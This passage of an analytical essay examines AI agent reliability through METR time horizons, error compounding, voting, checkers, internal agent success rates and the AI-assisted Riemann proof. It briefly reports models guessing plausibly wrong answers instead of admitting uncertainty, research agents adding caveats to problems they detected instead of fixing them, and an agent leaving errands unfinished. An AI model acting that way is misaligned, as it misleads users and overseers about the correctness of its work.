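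The answer therefore depends almost entirely on $d$. When a program can check the limit, as with a forbidden website or file, a developer can make $d$ close to 1, and the training-choice reading is probably correct. When the user has a limit in mind but hasn't stated it, the grader has to work out what the user would have wanted, which is what the model is bad at. Brockman's expectation that capable models can grade open-ended work gives some hope, but nobody has shown that the grader improves faster than the model it judges.

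The evidence from autumn 2026 favours training choices as the explanation for the problems with permission, but it doesn't settle whether they also explain the problems with honest reporting and unstated wishes. It comes from one company over about three months, and OpenAI hasn't published the results of its investigation into GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI traced the problems to a particular reward, and changing that reward also improved behaviour in situations the training didn't include, the case for a deeper regression would be much weaker. Developers already face the same issue with plain constraints, and the IFBench benchmark uses unfamiliar ones to test whether practice on one set carries over to another.

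## Reliability over long tasks

A model that follows an instruction once may not follow it the next time, and a long job gives it many chances to slip. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts, and its chance of succeeding in all $k$, are

$$1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad p^k$$

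With $p=0.7$ and five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.8%, and the chance that all five succeed is 17%. A mathematician looking for a proof cares about the first figure, because a computer can discard failed proofs, while someone who lets a model pay invoices cares about the second, because every payment has to be right.

A model does some tasks every time, some only sometimes, and others never. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Wilson Lee (2026) analysed about 7,000 runs of the Toolathlon benchmark, in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. The tasks involve software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops, and take about 20 tool calls on average. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, succeeded 38.6% of the time, though newer models would probably score much higher. Models succeeded at least once in 35% of the pairings of a model with a task,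 but in all three runs in only 12.5%. They succeeded in one or two runs in 22.5% of the pairings and failed all three in 65%.

### From one step to a hundred

The compounding rule for instructions, $p^N$, also applies to the steps of a task. To finish 100 steps with 80% probability, a model needs a success rate per step of

$$0.8^{1/100}\approx 0.998$$

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, calculate that 99% accuracy per step gives only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. By the same calculation, a model would need 99.98% accuracy per step to have about an 82% chance of completing 1,000 steps.

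This arithmetic would rule out almost any long project, including the Riemann proof with its 17 million lines of Lean, if mistakes were never corrected. Claude presumably got some lines wrong at the first attempt, but Lean rejected them and a person or a program fixed them. Since only uncorrected mistakes count, a model that makes a mistake in a share $e$ of its steps and repairs a share $s$ of those mistakes has an effective error rate of $e(1-s)$. A model that errs in 1% of its steps can therefore have an 80% chance of completing a 100-step task if it repairs about 78% of its mistakes. Developers can lengthen the tasks a model completes by reducing its mistakes or helping it catch more of them.

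### How METR estimates a time horizon

Steps are hard to compare between tasks, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures length in human time. It has skilled people attempt a set of tasks and estimates how long each one takes them. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to task length:

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

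Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, meaning the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%, or $h_{50}\times 4^{-1/\beta}$.

A two-hour horizon is easy to misread because somebody who already knew the project might need far less than two hours for a "two-hour" task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that such a task is one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the people who attempt them have about five years of relevant experience on average.

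The estimates are also very noisy for the strongest models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Timothy B. Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had too few failures to tell at what task length its success rate dropped. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) revised its collection in January, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

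Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, rejects the graph entirely, arguing that the human sample is small and biased and the tasks are contrived. METR concedes much of the criticism of the tasks, acknowledging that a program scores all of them, none involves working with other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. The lack of penalties matters most for reliability, because an agent that deletes the wrong file in a real company can't always try again.

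### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Suppose a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate, so that every extra minute of work adds the same risk. Its chance of success is then $2^{-t/h_{50}}$, and

$$h_{80}=h_{50}\,\log_2 1.25\approx 0.32\,h_{50}$$

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original collection of tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR measured its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. If the model's error rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes.

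So Opus 4.5 failed short tasks more often than its record on long ones would suggest. One explanation is that it couldn't do certain kinds of task, whatever their length. If it failed 16% of tasks at every length for this reason, and made mistakes at a constant rate on the rest, its 80% horizon would be 27 minutes, as METR found. The 16% is only chosen to fit that result, and tasks can differ in difficulty in more complicated ways. But if something like this is true, the gap between the two horizons mostly reflects uneven ability, and a model that made fewer mistakes over long tasks would still fail the kinds it couldn't do.

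A newer pair of figures comes closer to the constant-rate prediction. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, a quarter as long. The comparison with the earlier figures is rough, because METR had since changed its tasks and Mythos solved nearly all of them at the 50% level.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, objects that 50% is a low bar. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. An employer would want to know how long a task a model can complete at that reliability, but the published horizons can't settle this, because three assumptions that all fit the 50% measurement give very different answers at 99%. For Opus 4.5, a constant error rate implies 99% success on tasks of about 4 minutes, while extending METR's curve to 99% gives 7 seconds. If the model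 fails 16% of tasks at every length, it never reaches 99%.

### What goes wrong during a long run

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured accuracy at each step of a task to find out whether agents get worse as they go along. The nine models, mostly from 2024, did artificial tasks such as tracking account balances through a series of transactions. Within long runs, average accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Larger open models tended to be more accurate per step, but the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of model size was only 0.36.

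Part of this fall probably happens because errors carry forward. Once an agent has a balance wrong, later balances that depend on it are wrong too, even if the agent does every new sum correctly. Mittal found that agents rarely recovered after an error, which fits this explanation. In another task, agents had to follow a hidden chain by looking up one link at a time. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links, and none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen.

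Mittal also gave some agents a shortened history of their own work, to test whether long context was the cause. They did worse, so Mittal blames the number of steps. But shortening the history also removes information an agent may need, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of context length. The paper's projections to real benchmarks are unreliable, because its average accuracy of 61% per step implies 2% success over eight steps, not the 42% it gives.

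If errors became more frequent as a run went on, the 80% horizon would be more than a third of the 50% horizon. In METR's figures it is less than a third, so differences in difficulty must outweigh any increase in the error rate within runs, at least on METR's tasks.

Wilson Lee tried to hold difficulty constant by comparing successful and unsuccessful runs of the same model on the same task. For each task, he listed the tools used by most successful runs from other model families, then measured how closely each run kept to that list. Successful runs kept slightly closer to it, but the difference was undetectable in the first half of a run and clear only after three quarters. An unusual tool call also made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual. He estimates that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest by the three-quarter mark would raise their success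 rate by 8.8 points.

Lee's data don't fully support his conclusions that drift causes the failures and that greater capability alone can't fix them. When a run is already failing, the model may call extra tools to try to recover, which would make drift a symptom of the failure. Drift's late appearance fits this explanation at least as well as Lee's. His restart rule also requires knowing what successful runs look like, which nobody knows for a new task. And he didn't test whether reliability improves between model generations.

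*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models solve tasks separately from which tasks they can solve at all. Most of the team works at the UK's AI Security Institute. They ran three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026, five times on each task under each of two conditions. They also reused results from hacking challenges with a wider set of models. To measure reliability, they took only the tasks a model had solved in at least two runs and calculated how often it solved them. Newer models repeated their successes more often on five of six benchmarks, which covered mathematics, software, expert knowledge and hacking. The exception was HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The gains were often larger on the hardest tasks.

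This is good evidence that models become more reliable in the ordinary course of development, although it can't separate the effect of scale from that of better training. However, a model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the run counted as solved if any of them was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, in runs where nobody told the model whether it was right, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Models are therefore less reliable for a user who gets one answer than these results suggest.

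### Work inside OpenAI and Google

Benchmark tasks are clearly stated and easy to score, unlike much real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) provided the first detailed data on real work at an AI company, covering tasks that the company's researchers give to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The success rates excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. The success rate rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

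The November sequel, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates the share of tasks that agents complete on their own. From March to October, OpenAI's estimate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with others from the same report, as given in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories may overlap.

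| Kind of work | Agents succeed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

In November, Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared these data with the benchmarks. It puts the length of tasks that agents complete with 80% success at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model. Naam also estimated current models' 80% horizons on METR's benchmark, using the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41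 times Google's, which implies horizons of roughly nine and six hours. By his estimate, the fast scenario in *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast, is more than 100 times too high.

Naam's adjusted figure of sixteen minutes is consistent with agents finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks alone. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for OpenAI's two groups of tasks and draw METR's kind of curve through the October results, it crosses 50% at about 2 hours 13 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes. The curve is very flat, as it was for Opus 4.5. The table suggests that this is because agents do some kinds of work well and others badly, so they fail at tasks of every length. An extrapolation this far beyond two points isn't convincing by itself, and the exact match with Naam's figure is partly luck.

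The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes at 50% and 13 minutes at 80%. Over seven months, the 50% horizon inside OpenAI grew about 2.6-fold, while METR's doubling time of 89 days would predict a roughly fivefold rise. The 80% horizon barely grew. This supports Naam's further claim that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The engineering view predicts progress on both measures, but only the 50% horizon, the easier one, has grown much.

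### Is the comparison fair?

Naam had to adjust OpenAI's number because agents also fail when researchers give them ambiguous or impossible requests or when their tools break. If a share $u$ of tasks is impossible as stated, an agent that succeeds on 80% of the possible ones will succeed on only $0.8(1-u)$ of all tasks. With $u$ at 10%, a measured success rate of 72% corresponds to 80% on the possible tasks. On the October curve, that adjustment alone would raise the horizon from 16 minutes to 32, so any such estimate is very sensitive to the allowance for bad requests. Naam accepts some uncertainty here but says it doesn't change any of his conclusions much, and a doubling would still leave a sixteenfold gap.

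But it isn't obvious that ambiguous requests should be excluded from the comparison. People often give their colleagues unclear requests, and a competent colleague asks what they meant. If an agent guesses instead and fails, the agent is at fault. Users of GPT-6.2 Astra complain about this kind of failure, in which the model misses wishes they didn't state. Tasks that nobody could have done are different, and a fair comparison should exclude them.

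METR and OpenAI also measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's tasks come from researchers who know their projects well. Naam reports that experts could be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. Correcting for the full tenfold difference shrinks the gap to about three- or fourfold, or two doublings at most. If real-world horizons doubled every five months, closing that gap would take less than a year. The correction accounts for most of the gap, but it doesn't change the evidence that the 80% horizon has been slow to move.

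Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI warns that changes in those choices may explain part of the rise since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). People may have learned which jobs suit an agent, which would make the newer models look better than they are. They may equally have started delegating harder jobs as the models improved, which would hide progress and could by itself keep the 80% horizon from rising. A researcher who steps in early may also interrupt an agent that would have finished alone. None of this happens on a benchmark, where every model gets the same tasks.

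The researchers value these agents highly despite their failures. In a survey that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. An agent that fails half the time is still useful to a person who can easily spot the failures and run several agents at once, but it is far less useful where nobody checks its work.

METR's report of 5 November on research at Anthropic seems to conflict with Naam's account. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from this that models may be less than a year from fully automating their own improvement. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno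 a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports two facts that reconcile the two accounts. The index behind the figure covers tasks that are easy to check, so METR warns that it may overstate the gain. And Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them rather than working autonomously. Progress can be fast without an agent that works unaided all day, as long as people catch its mistakes. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't examine the estimate closely.

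### Can errors reach zero?

Mittal argues that because accuracy per step never reaches 100%, failure on a long enough task is a mathematical certainty. This is equally true of people, so an argument against language models in particular has to be based on a source of error that people don't have.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to explain such errors. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. The paper discusses arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model that closely reproduces the statistics of that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

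Later training often makes matters worse, they argue, because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p$ points on average, which always beats zero. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $c/(1-c)$ points. Guessing pays only if

$$p-(1-p)\frac{c}{1-c}>0,\quad\text{which means}\quad p>c$$

With $c=0.9$, a mistake loses nine points, so a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds 90%. Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. People can't recall a birthday they read once either, and they usually admit it. Declining doesn't complete a long task, but the limit applies to guessing from memory, so an agent can look up a missing fact if it detects the gap.

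Subhabrata Majumdar's argument doesn't depend on training at all. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines the reliability ceiling of a task as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can remove:

$$R^*=\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

$X$ is the input, $Y$ is the right output, $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ before seeing the input, and $I(X;Y)$ is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. A model's output can't contain more information about the right output than its input did, so no design or amount of scale can beat $R^*$. If the right output takes 10 bits to pin down and the request supplies 9 of them, $R^*$ is 9/10, or 0.9. This ceiling is the share of the needed information that the input supplies, not a success rate. With one bit missing, a model may have only an even chance of an exact match.

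Majumdar splits the gap between $R^*$ and 1 into two parts. One is information that exists but isn't in the prompt, such as a company's code or a user's preferences. The other is information that has no fixed value, such as what makes a poem good, since readers disagree about it. A formal proof or a completely specified program has no gap, so its ceiling is 1. This limits what the theorem can show about models, because agents also fail on well-specified tasks.

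The theorem assumes only that whoever answers can see the input and nothing else, so a human assistant given the same prompt would face the same ceiling. But people usually have more input. Somebody who has worked for the same manager for five years knows which flights she likes, and asks when unsure. Developers can supply some of this context through documents, stored notes and clarifying questions, and Majumdar proves that added context raises the ceiling. The theorem is therefore a reason to work on context. It would support the new-method view only if some necessary context, such as the skill that comes with practice, can't go into a prompt.

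Majumdar also cites proofs that hallucination is inevitable for any computable model. He notes that the proofs don't establish how often errors must occur. They would hold even for a model that made one error in a trillion answers, a rate too low to matter in practice.

### Checking and voting

Engineers routinely build dependable systems from undependable parts, and the usual method is redundancy. If three independent attempts are each right with probability 0.95, the majority is right with probability

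$$0.95^3+3\times 0.95^2\times 0.05\approx 0.993$$

Patel and colleagues, whose company sells software for building agents, propose splitting a long task into small actions and voting on each. A model with 95% accuracy per step would complete a 100-step task 0.6% of the time. Voting among three attempts at each step would raise that to 48%. Five attempts would cut the error per step to about 0.1% and raise the success rate to 89%, using five times the compute.

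Voting helps this much only if the attempts' errors are independent. Suppose that on 3% of steps every attempt fails, because the model misunderstands something or has learned a false fact, and that the other errors are independent. Each attempt is still right 95% of the time, but three votes now reduce the error only from 5% to 3.1%. The 100-step job succeeds about 4% of the time instead of 48%, and no number of votes can bring the error below 3%. Using models from several companies may help, provided they don't fail on the same steps.

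A majority vote over a model's three runs is right when at least two of them succeed. By Lee's counts, this would have happened in 23.4% of cases, slightly below the 23.6% success rate of a single run. Voting can only help on tasks where the model is usually right, and on most tasks in this benchmark it wasn't. A perfect checker that picked out any successful run would have reached 35%.

So a checker is worth more than a vote wherever one exists. McFadyen and colleagues measured its value on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. When models learned whether each answer was right, repeated attempts raised their score by 25.2 points. Without that feedback, the gain was 9.3. Real work rarely comes with such perfect feedback, but an imperfect checker can do a lot. If it accepts a correct result with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$, the share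 of accepted results that are correct is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

OpenAI's agents succeed only 25% of the time when writing code that serves models. If such an agent could keep trying until a checker accepted its work, and the checker were right in 95% of cases, the agent would deliver correct work 86% of the time. If the checker accepted half of the wrong results, the figure would fall to 39%.

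When work has a good automatic test, known methods can make models much more reliable at a cost that developers can estimate. Without such a test, reliability depends on whether a model can judge work that it couldn't reliably produce. McFadyen and colleagues give some reason for optimism. In a small pilot, they found that a language model choosing among several answers recovered much of the lost performance on some benchmarks. But TechRadar reports that at OpenAI, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct, and a checker tends to miss such mistakes.

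Agents also don't always fix the faults they detect. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents' own automated reviews identified many of the problems that human experts later found. The agents added caveats and continued in the same direction, leaving more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The experts rejected both of the agents' papers.

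## Solving hard problems and failing simple ones

A model with uneven ability, often called jaggedness, succeeds on tasks that people find hard but keeps failing some kinds of task that people find easy. This differs from unreliability, where a model sometimes fails a task it can do. Extra attempts or a majority vote help with unreliability but not with jaggedness.

Repeating every task shows how much of each fault a model has. Let $p_i$ be its chance of success on task $i$ and $\bar p$ its average over all tasks. The variance of a single result then splits into two parts:

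$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between tasks}}+\underbrace{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}_{\text{between attempts}}$$

If a model always passes half its tasks and always fails the rest, all the variation in its results is between tasks, whereas if it passes every task half the time, all the variation is between attempts at the same task. By Wilson Lee's counts for the Toolathlon benchmark, about 59% of the variation was between pairings of a model with a task, and 41% was between attempts at the same pairing. His pairings mix strong and weak models, so the 59% share would probably be smaller for any single model.

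A model's ability is uneven if its order of task difficulty differs from ours. Consistent failure on some tasks isn't enough to show this, because people consistently fail some tasks too. One way to measure the difference is to take pairs of tasks, one easier for people than the other, and find the share of pairs in which the model does better on the one people find harder. That share is zero if the model's order matches ours, and about half if the two orders are unrelated.

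### Why human difficulty is a poor guide

*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that AI has now overtaken people in arguably their most difficult mental work. That work may be the most difficult for people, but in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers and intelligence tests long before they could see or move like a one-year-old. He argued that people see and move without effort because evolution had refined both abilities over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because we are bad at it.

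How hard a task is for a language model depends partly on how much of the training text covers it and whether a program can score the model's practice. The training text includes a lot of mathematics, and a program can check many of the answers, but there is little text about a particular customer's unstated wishes and no easy way for a program to score guesses about them.

Forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved were far off. Just before the proof came out, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a solution around 2035, according to Mowshowitz. Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof by 2050, and that expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another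 Millennium Prize problem in 2026. (The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.) Most of these forecasters presumably reasoned from how long the problem had gone unsolved.

Human difficulty is still some guide to what models get wrong. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested models from three families (GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM) on five kinds of task, including addition and anagrams, and graded the questions by how hard people would find them. Within a kind of task, questions that were harder for people were generally harder for the models too.

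Larger and more heavily tuned models answered more questions correctly, but there was still no range of easy questions on which users could rely on them. Later models more often gave a plausible wrong answer where early models had often avoided the question, and people checking the answers missed many of the errors. Kalai and colleagues' account of how tests reward guessing probably explains the shift from avoiding questions to answering them wrongly.

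The newest models in that study belong to the GPT-4 generation, so its error rates are out of date. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models repeat their successes more often. This is encouraging, but the finding covers only tasks that a model had already solved, regardless of how hard people find them. It doesn't show that there is a range of easy questions that current models reliably answer correctly. Zhan and colleagues' test of exact word counts suggests that even Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no such range.

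### The mathematics results of 2026

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but somebody already knows the answers to those problems. Results on open problems are stronger evidence, since the model can't have read the solution. According to Understanding AI, the first notable one came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a somewhat famous problem in geometry. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 results at once.

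Outsiders have checked the October results less thoroughly than the Riemann proof. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) says he downloaded every Lean proof that OpenAI supplied and confirmed that each was internally consistent, but understood none of them. A consistent proof may not prove what its manuscript claims, and people still need to check the results that have no Lean proof.

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, a good estimate of it is $\operatorname{Li}(x)=\int_2^x dt/\ln t$. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for some constant $C$,

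$$|\pi(x)-\operatorname{Li}(x)|\le C\,\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$$

There are about 37.6 billion primes up to $x$ = one trillion, where $\sqrt{x}$ is only a million, so the error would be tiny. The *quasi-Riemann hypothesis* allows a larger error by replacing $\sqrt{x}$ with $x^{\theta}$ for some $\theta$ below 1. OpenAI announced a proof of this weaker statement on 6 October, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the paper that he had never expected to see even the weaker result in his lifetime, and that the full proof was several orders of magnitude more shocking.

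The people checking Levent Alpöge's code first had to establish what it proved, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would be worthless. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the theorem exactly matches the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several checking programs then accepted an exported copy of the proof. Two of these programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

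The table adds later checks from unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they established |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November | Lean and Mathlib communities | The code proves the standard statement, and several checkers accept it |
| By 22 November | Andrew Sutherland, MIT | The five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms |
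| 25 November | Luke Sernau and colleagues, Anthropic | Shorter versions, one of about 76,000 lines, prove the same results |
| 26 November | Michael Rubinstein, University of Waterloo | The 76,000-line version passes the software checks |

The proof also covers the part of the generalised Riemann hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in regular sequences, such as the primes that end in 3. It doesn't cover every broader version of the conjecture.

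So there is very little doubt that the theorem is true, but people don't yet understand the proof. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that no mathematician has read the shortened code through, according to the notes published with it. Rubinstein is writing an account for human readers, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. His draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on that date, but this is little evidence that the proof is wrong, because the institute's rules require publication, two further years and general acceptance.

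### What people and repeated attempts contributed

Alpöge has a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton and won the prize for America's top young researcher in the subject, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. In the note Mowshowitz quotes, he says he had the plan to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and steered the work to the right analogue of that setting in the real problem. Claude then began making suggestions that amazed him. For example, the argument chains together many steps called theta lifts, and Claude proposed a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$ for a sum over primes up to $X$. Alpöge counts tens of such moments and says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

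This is his own recollection, and he works for the company that makes Claude. But it is believable that a person chose the direction and the model supplied much of the invention along the way. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a press report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

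Other people's work mattered too. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with an OpenAI announcement about a related determinant method and ends on 16 November. This matches the roughly six weeks that Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* gives for the collaboration. Anthropic had already been working on the hypothesis with Claude before then, it said in August. It didn't expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof at that point, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

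Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many attempts failed before one succeeded. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that the announcement didn't say which version of Claude Alpöge had used. He also didn't disclose how much computing power the proof took, which Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) regards as central to understanding how the proof was possible.

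Business Today, citing The Guardian, puts the Navier–Stokes effort at $15 million and 10,000 AI systems. If each system had worked independently with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed would have been about 99.995%. This calculation doesn't describe what OpenAI did, because real agents share their findings, but it shows that a large group can be almost certain to solve a problem even when each member has very little chance of solving it.

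That result also built on human research. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) traces a parallel effort by Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster to a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. According to ETV Bharat, Buckmaster said OpenAI had reached its answer by the route he and Alpöge were following. Critics accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, and OpenAI strongly denies wrongdoing.

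Selection may also explain the successes: if a company tries thousands of open problems and announces the ones it solves, those may just be the problems that happened to suit its model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, accepts that this was a reasonable question about earlier results. He argues that it no longer applies, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. This seems right to me about mathematics, but it doesn't extend to work that nobody would put on a list of great problems.

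The proof's 17 million lines are a poor measure of its difficulty. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Alpöge's bet that most of the code is unnecessary. ITHome reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code, and that the rest builds the mathematical tools the argument needs. Claude wrote all the code for the shorter versions, with direction and advice from Sernau and his colleagues. One outside developer said he had got about 70% of the way to his own short version using GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription. Shortening a known proof evidently takes far fewer resources than some people feared, but that doesn't show how many were needed to find the proof.

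### Simple failures in recent models

Failures on simple tasks are harder to document because the examples go out of date quickly, and an old failure on a trick question is no evidence about a model from November 2026. A popular kind of test changes one detail of a familiar puzzle. In January 2025, for example, o1 got a two-door version of the Monty Hall puzzle wrong. Once such a question circulates, developers can train on it, so a later success may only reflect that training. Even ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that people find easy, has needed new versions as models improved.

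Chess is a cleaner test, because the rules are fixed and a program can tell whether a move is legal. The post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, July 2026) summarises results from ChessBench, a chess benchmark for language models. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was rated 1149, about the level of a casual player. By the standard rating formula, it would score about 12% of the points against a club player rated 1500. It forfeited up to 8.5% of its games by making an illegal move, and weaker models forfeited up to about a third.

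The post's conclusion that models don't maintain an adequate picture of the board is too strong for Gemini, the best of them. Gemini forfeits 8.5% of its games through illegal moves, which is about one illegal move in 450 if it makes 40 moves a game. It could hardly do that well without keeping track of most of the position most of the time. Its illegal moves look more like unreliability than inability, and its weak play is the more systematic failure.

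The post also reports that Claude Opus, whose version it doesn't name, went from 8% legal moves to 73% when it was given a list of the legal moves. Working out which moves are legal was clearly a large part of the problem. But the model still failed to give a legal move 27% of the time even with the list, so something else was wrong too, perhaps the format of its answers.

These figures need some caution. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the summary after the author had pressed it to drop its objections, and the models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. People also usually see the board, while a language model works from text. Many casual players would soon make an illegal move if they had to play from written notation alone.

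The evidence on everyday tasks, which people can do without special training, is more recent. GPT-6 Astra left errands unfinished in LifeVal, though some of these cases may reflect caution, and users have complained that GPT-6.2 Astra misjudges what they want.

Opinions differ on how well language models write. In his newsletter of 26 November, Mowshowitz calls AI models remarkably bad at writing. He quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who finds it very hard to get good prose from them but considers Astra by far the best. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thinks Google's Gemini Neon is great at writing. None of the three reports scores from readers who didn't know which model had written each text.

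There is good evidence that the newest models have uneven abilities, but stronger evidence that they are highly capable. Independent programs have checked the Riemann proof line by line, whereas the evidence of unevenness includes second-hand chess figures for older models and judgments of prose, which are a matter of taste.

### Does a simple failure discredit a hard success?

Sceptics often argue that anyone who really understood a subject would get its easy questions right, so a model that gets them wrong must be imitating understanding. The argument is reasonable for people, because human abilities tend to be correlated. A student who can prove theorems can nearly always add fractions, and if she couldn't, we would suspect her of copying.

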